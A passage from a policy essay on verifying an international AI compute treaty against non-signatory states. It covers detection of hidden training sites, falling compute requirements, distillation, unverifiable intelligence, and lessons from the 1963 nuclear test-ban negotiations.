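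The result for 10^27 FLOP assumes that the state outside the treaty has only one cluster of this size and is not hiding a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites ten times as large. Spreading a run over many small sites would also make it harder to detect.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how the group tightened its draft treaty against secret distributed training networks. The draft had set the registration threshold by computing speed and connections between chips. It now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret network and forces its owner to run five times as many sites. The figures come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. MIRI also relies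 on the initial chip count, inspections and whistleblowers. The owner of a secret network could never be sure that every technician would keep quiet.

Most of this protection doesn't apply inside non-signatory states. Chip tracking still helps because it limits how many chips can leak out of member states, and people who know about secret work can still reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies begin with the people and organisations likely to do forbidden research, then look for signs of hiring or chip rentals. This looks like the best approach to small sites because it doesn't depend on building size. But small sites employ fewer people, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they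 are.

### How fast the required compute is falling

Scher and colleagues assume that the required compute falls by a factor of three each year, which was also the central estimate of a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, also from 2024 research.

Most newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' test results with their training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run that has reached each level of capability. One way of averaging the results gives sixtyfold, though the overall best guess is twentyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of these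 studies, gives a best guess of tenfold and an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

The evidence behind all these numbers is poor. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and AI models can do well on tests without being equally good at other work. The review also reports a criticism that one of the statistical models could overstate the rate by up to nine times.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that algorithmic progress is slower for small training runs. It compares older and newer model designs at several scales and finds that the newer ones save more compute as runs get larger. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. Every proposed cap is far above 10^16 FLOP, however, so this gives signatories only some reassurance about small clusters. According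 to Epoch AI, extrapolating the results to 10^23 FLOP implies efficiency gains of about 2.2-fold a year, though the experiments stopped at 10^18.

The energy efficiency of AI hardware also rises by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. After three years at that rate, 10 MW would support about 27,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, so the largest run below the detection limit would grow from 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

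The next table shows what a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need in three years at several of these rates. Training it now takes a 100 MW site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 116 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Training run in three years | H100-equivalents for 116 days | Power, with chips 40% more efficient each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 9,000 | 3.3 MW |
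| 3-fold | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 1.3 MW |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 460 | 170 kW |
| 10-fold | 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 36 kW |
| 20-fold | 10^23 FLOP | 13 | 5 kW |

Even at the slowest rate, the site shrinks below what satellites can detect. This would take about 19 months at threefold a year and less than 11 at tenfold. Signatories could lower the cap to keep up, but they would soon be forbidding runs they couldn't see.

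A treaty would probably slow this decline. Epoch AI's review suggests that much of the past improvement came from better data, some of it produced by larger models, and from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale. A cap would restrict both among the signatories, and the MIRI draft also bans research on efficiency. A non-signatory that cannot buy new chips would also miss the hardware gains, and without those the site in the threefold row would still need 3.7 MW. But nobody has measured how much a research ban would slow the decline.

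### Which part of a treaty fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute treaty into three tasks: stopping forbidden work at known sites, making sure that new chips go only to those sites, and finding existing hidden capacity. They conclude that the search for hidden capacity will fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

They reason that the first two tasks deal with chips that somebody has already located. Inspectors can watch each chip at a known site however low the cap is, and as a last resort they can cut the power. Governments can follow new chips from the few factories that make them, or halt production. Lower caps make both jobs more expensive, because more people could break the rules, but not impossible. A search for hidden sites has no such last resort, and it gets harder as the sites shrink.

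Secret chip factories might become practical one day, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain larger and easier to find than the data centres that matter under the same cap. They also found that existing proposals focus more on known sites than on the other two tasks. They don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, since progress there may be harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking is plausible, but it covers only what is technically possible. It leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, and a government could refuse inspectors long before a technical limit mattered. Their analysis is also about a regime that covers every state. A non-signatory has no monitored sites, so the first task doesn't exist there, and the second covers only what signatories' own firms sell. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if every new chip is under control, inspectors need to search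 for hidden sites only once, when the treaty begins. For an outsider with its own chip industry, the search would never end. Signatories watching a state outside the treaty would therefore depend most on the search for hidden sites, which is the task that fails first.

### Capacity is not use

Even if the signatories find a site and estimate its size correctly, they will know what the outsider could train there but not what it is training.

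Inspectors could settle this at a member's data centre by accounting for the chips' time. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 278 million of them in 8-bit arithmetic. If inspectors can show that at least 69 percent of the hours went to permitted work, too few remain for a forbidden run. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.96 percent.

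Baker and colleagues list six ways to check such claims. Three use hardware at the site: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as the power meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues say a state may be able to do only the last of these alone, though a whistleblower could also reach the signatories without the outside state's consent.

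Much of the monitoring hardware isn't ready yet. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace it, so a treaty would not have to wait. However, inspections can serve as a substitute only between treaty members.

Estimates based on capacity also tend to overstate how much compute a developer will use for its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If its owner used a third of that for one final run, the run would take about 10^27 FLOP. Signatories that assumed the run used the site's full capacity would overestimate it threefold. They could not safely assume the smaller figure, though, because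 a government in a hurry could skip most of the experiments.

### Gains that need no large run

A state can also obtain a more capable AI system without a large training run. For example, it can train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method loosely called distillation. DeepSeek did this with its R1 model, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. R1 scored 97.3 percent on MATH, a mathematics test, and 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent.

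Training the 32-billion-parameter model on R1's output took little compute. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of that output can be enough. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring of a run would begin under the MIRI draft. This figure excludes the compute used for R1 and for the smaller model's earlier training, but a state outside the treaty that downloads both models doesn't have to repeat that work.

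The savings from distillation are limited. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8 percent on the science questions. Distilled models often do worse on work that the tests don't cover, and learning complex reasoning usually also takes large-scale trial and error. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed several times over, but probably not tenfold across a broad range of abilities. Distillation is also mainly a way to catch up with existing models, and companies can keep their strongest models private.

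A state outside the treaty could also take a model whose weights are public and train it further. According to Epoch AI, the best of these models were on average only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. The MIRI draft caps such training at 10^23 FLOP for its members, but a non-signatory could ignore the cap.

A model can also give better answers if it uses more compute for each one. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules based on training compute and finds none that imposes a duty on inference. Satellite monitoring would still detect some of this activity, since large-scale inference also needs chips and power. But a large cluster that only runs a finished model could become more dangerous without any change in the training FLOP that a treaty counts.

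How much these routes matter depends on the treaty's goal. They are a smaller threat if the goal is to stop anyone from going far beyond today's models, because they mostly help an outsider catch up to a level others have already reached. If the goal is to keep today's best capabilities from spreading, they are a serious gap that better satellites would not close.

### Evidence that others cannot check

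A government may know about a hidden project and still be unable to convince others. According to Scher and colleagues, the technical body in the MIRI draft relies mainly on the treaty's members for important intelligence. But an agency with a source inside a foreign laboratory may withhold the details to avoid exposing that person. Third parties find national intelligence hard to verify, which Baker and colleagues count among its weaknesses.

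A dispute about nuclear testing is an example. On 6 February 2026, an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the claim groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

The test-ban treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the threshold of about 500 tonnes of TNT above which the network can identify explosions. The CTBTO (2026), the treaty's organisation, said it could not confidently determine their cause from this data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a signal from the region of China's old test site. The signal had some features of an explosion, but earthquakes can produce the same pattern, and Liang reports that NORSAR could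 neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

The treaty has procedures for settling such disputes, but nobody can use them until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

The accusation came more than five and a half years after the event, whereas a training run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents would be over in four months. The evidence about a data centre would also be weaker in one respect. Everyone agrees that something shook the ground in June 2020, and the dispute is about the cause, but a satellite image of a data centre shows only a legal building operating normally.

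### How much doubt to accept

More data would not settle every argument, because governments also disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about this in the early 1960s, when they tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites.

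The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about the number of inspections. In 1960 the Americans suggested 20 a year and the Soviets offered three, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". After two informal conversations in late 1962, they believed that the Americans would accept two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that no interpreter had been present. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and the Soviets said they might agree to two or three.

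Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. American officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing anyway. Better instruments might have narrowed the gap between the two numbers. In September 1962, scientists from both countries endorsed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. But President Kennedy said that two or three stations would be far too few, and his science adviser thought too little was known about Soviet earthquakes to do without inspections.

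On 15 July 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The American and British negotiators replied that they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without any inspection, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The three governments signed the treaty three weeks later. It left underground testing legal, and the United States began preparing for larger underground tests the same month.

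The negotiators settled for banning what they could monitor from outside. Signatories to an AI treaty could do the same by capping training runs at 10^27 FLOP, a limit that satellite monitoring can support for now, instead of 10^24. The drawback would be similar, since all runs below the cap would stay legal, including some that MIRI considers too dangerous to allow.

Daley expects a similar contest over AI. Governments would have to decide the smallest hidden training run that monitoring must detect, and how reliably and quickly it must do so. Opponents of a treaty could present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody could verify it. More intrusive monitoring might answer their objections, but the monitored state would resist it because it would also reveal more military and commercial secrets. But Daley is writing about an agreement between the United States and China. Signatories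 have no access to bargain over with a non-signatory, so they can only decide how much doubt about that state's activities they will tolerate.

Small doubts about individual countries add up. Suppose 40 states stay outside the treaty and, for each one, signatories are 99 percent sure that it has no hidden cluster large enough to matter. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 has one is still about 33 percent. A government that would leave the treaty over a risk of that size could not be a stable member, no matter how good its satellites were.

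In negotiating the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States guarded against such doubts by securing a right to withdraw. It gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in return for Soviet acceptance of that right. The final text requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In October 1964 China, which had not signed, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect it. None of the three original parties withdrew.
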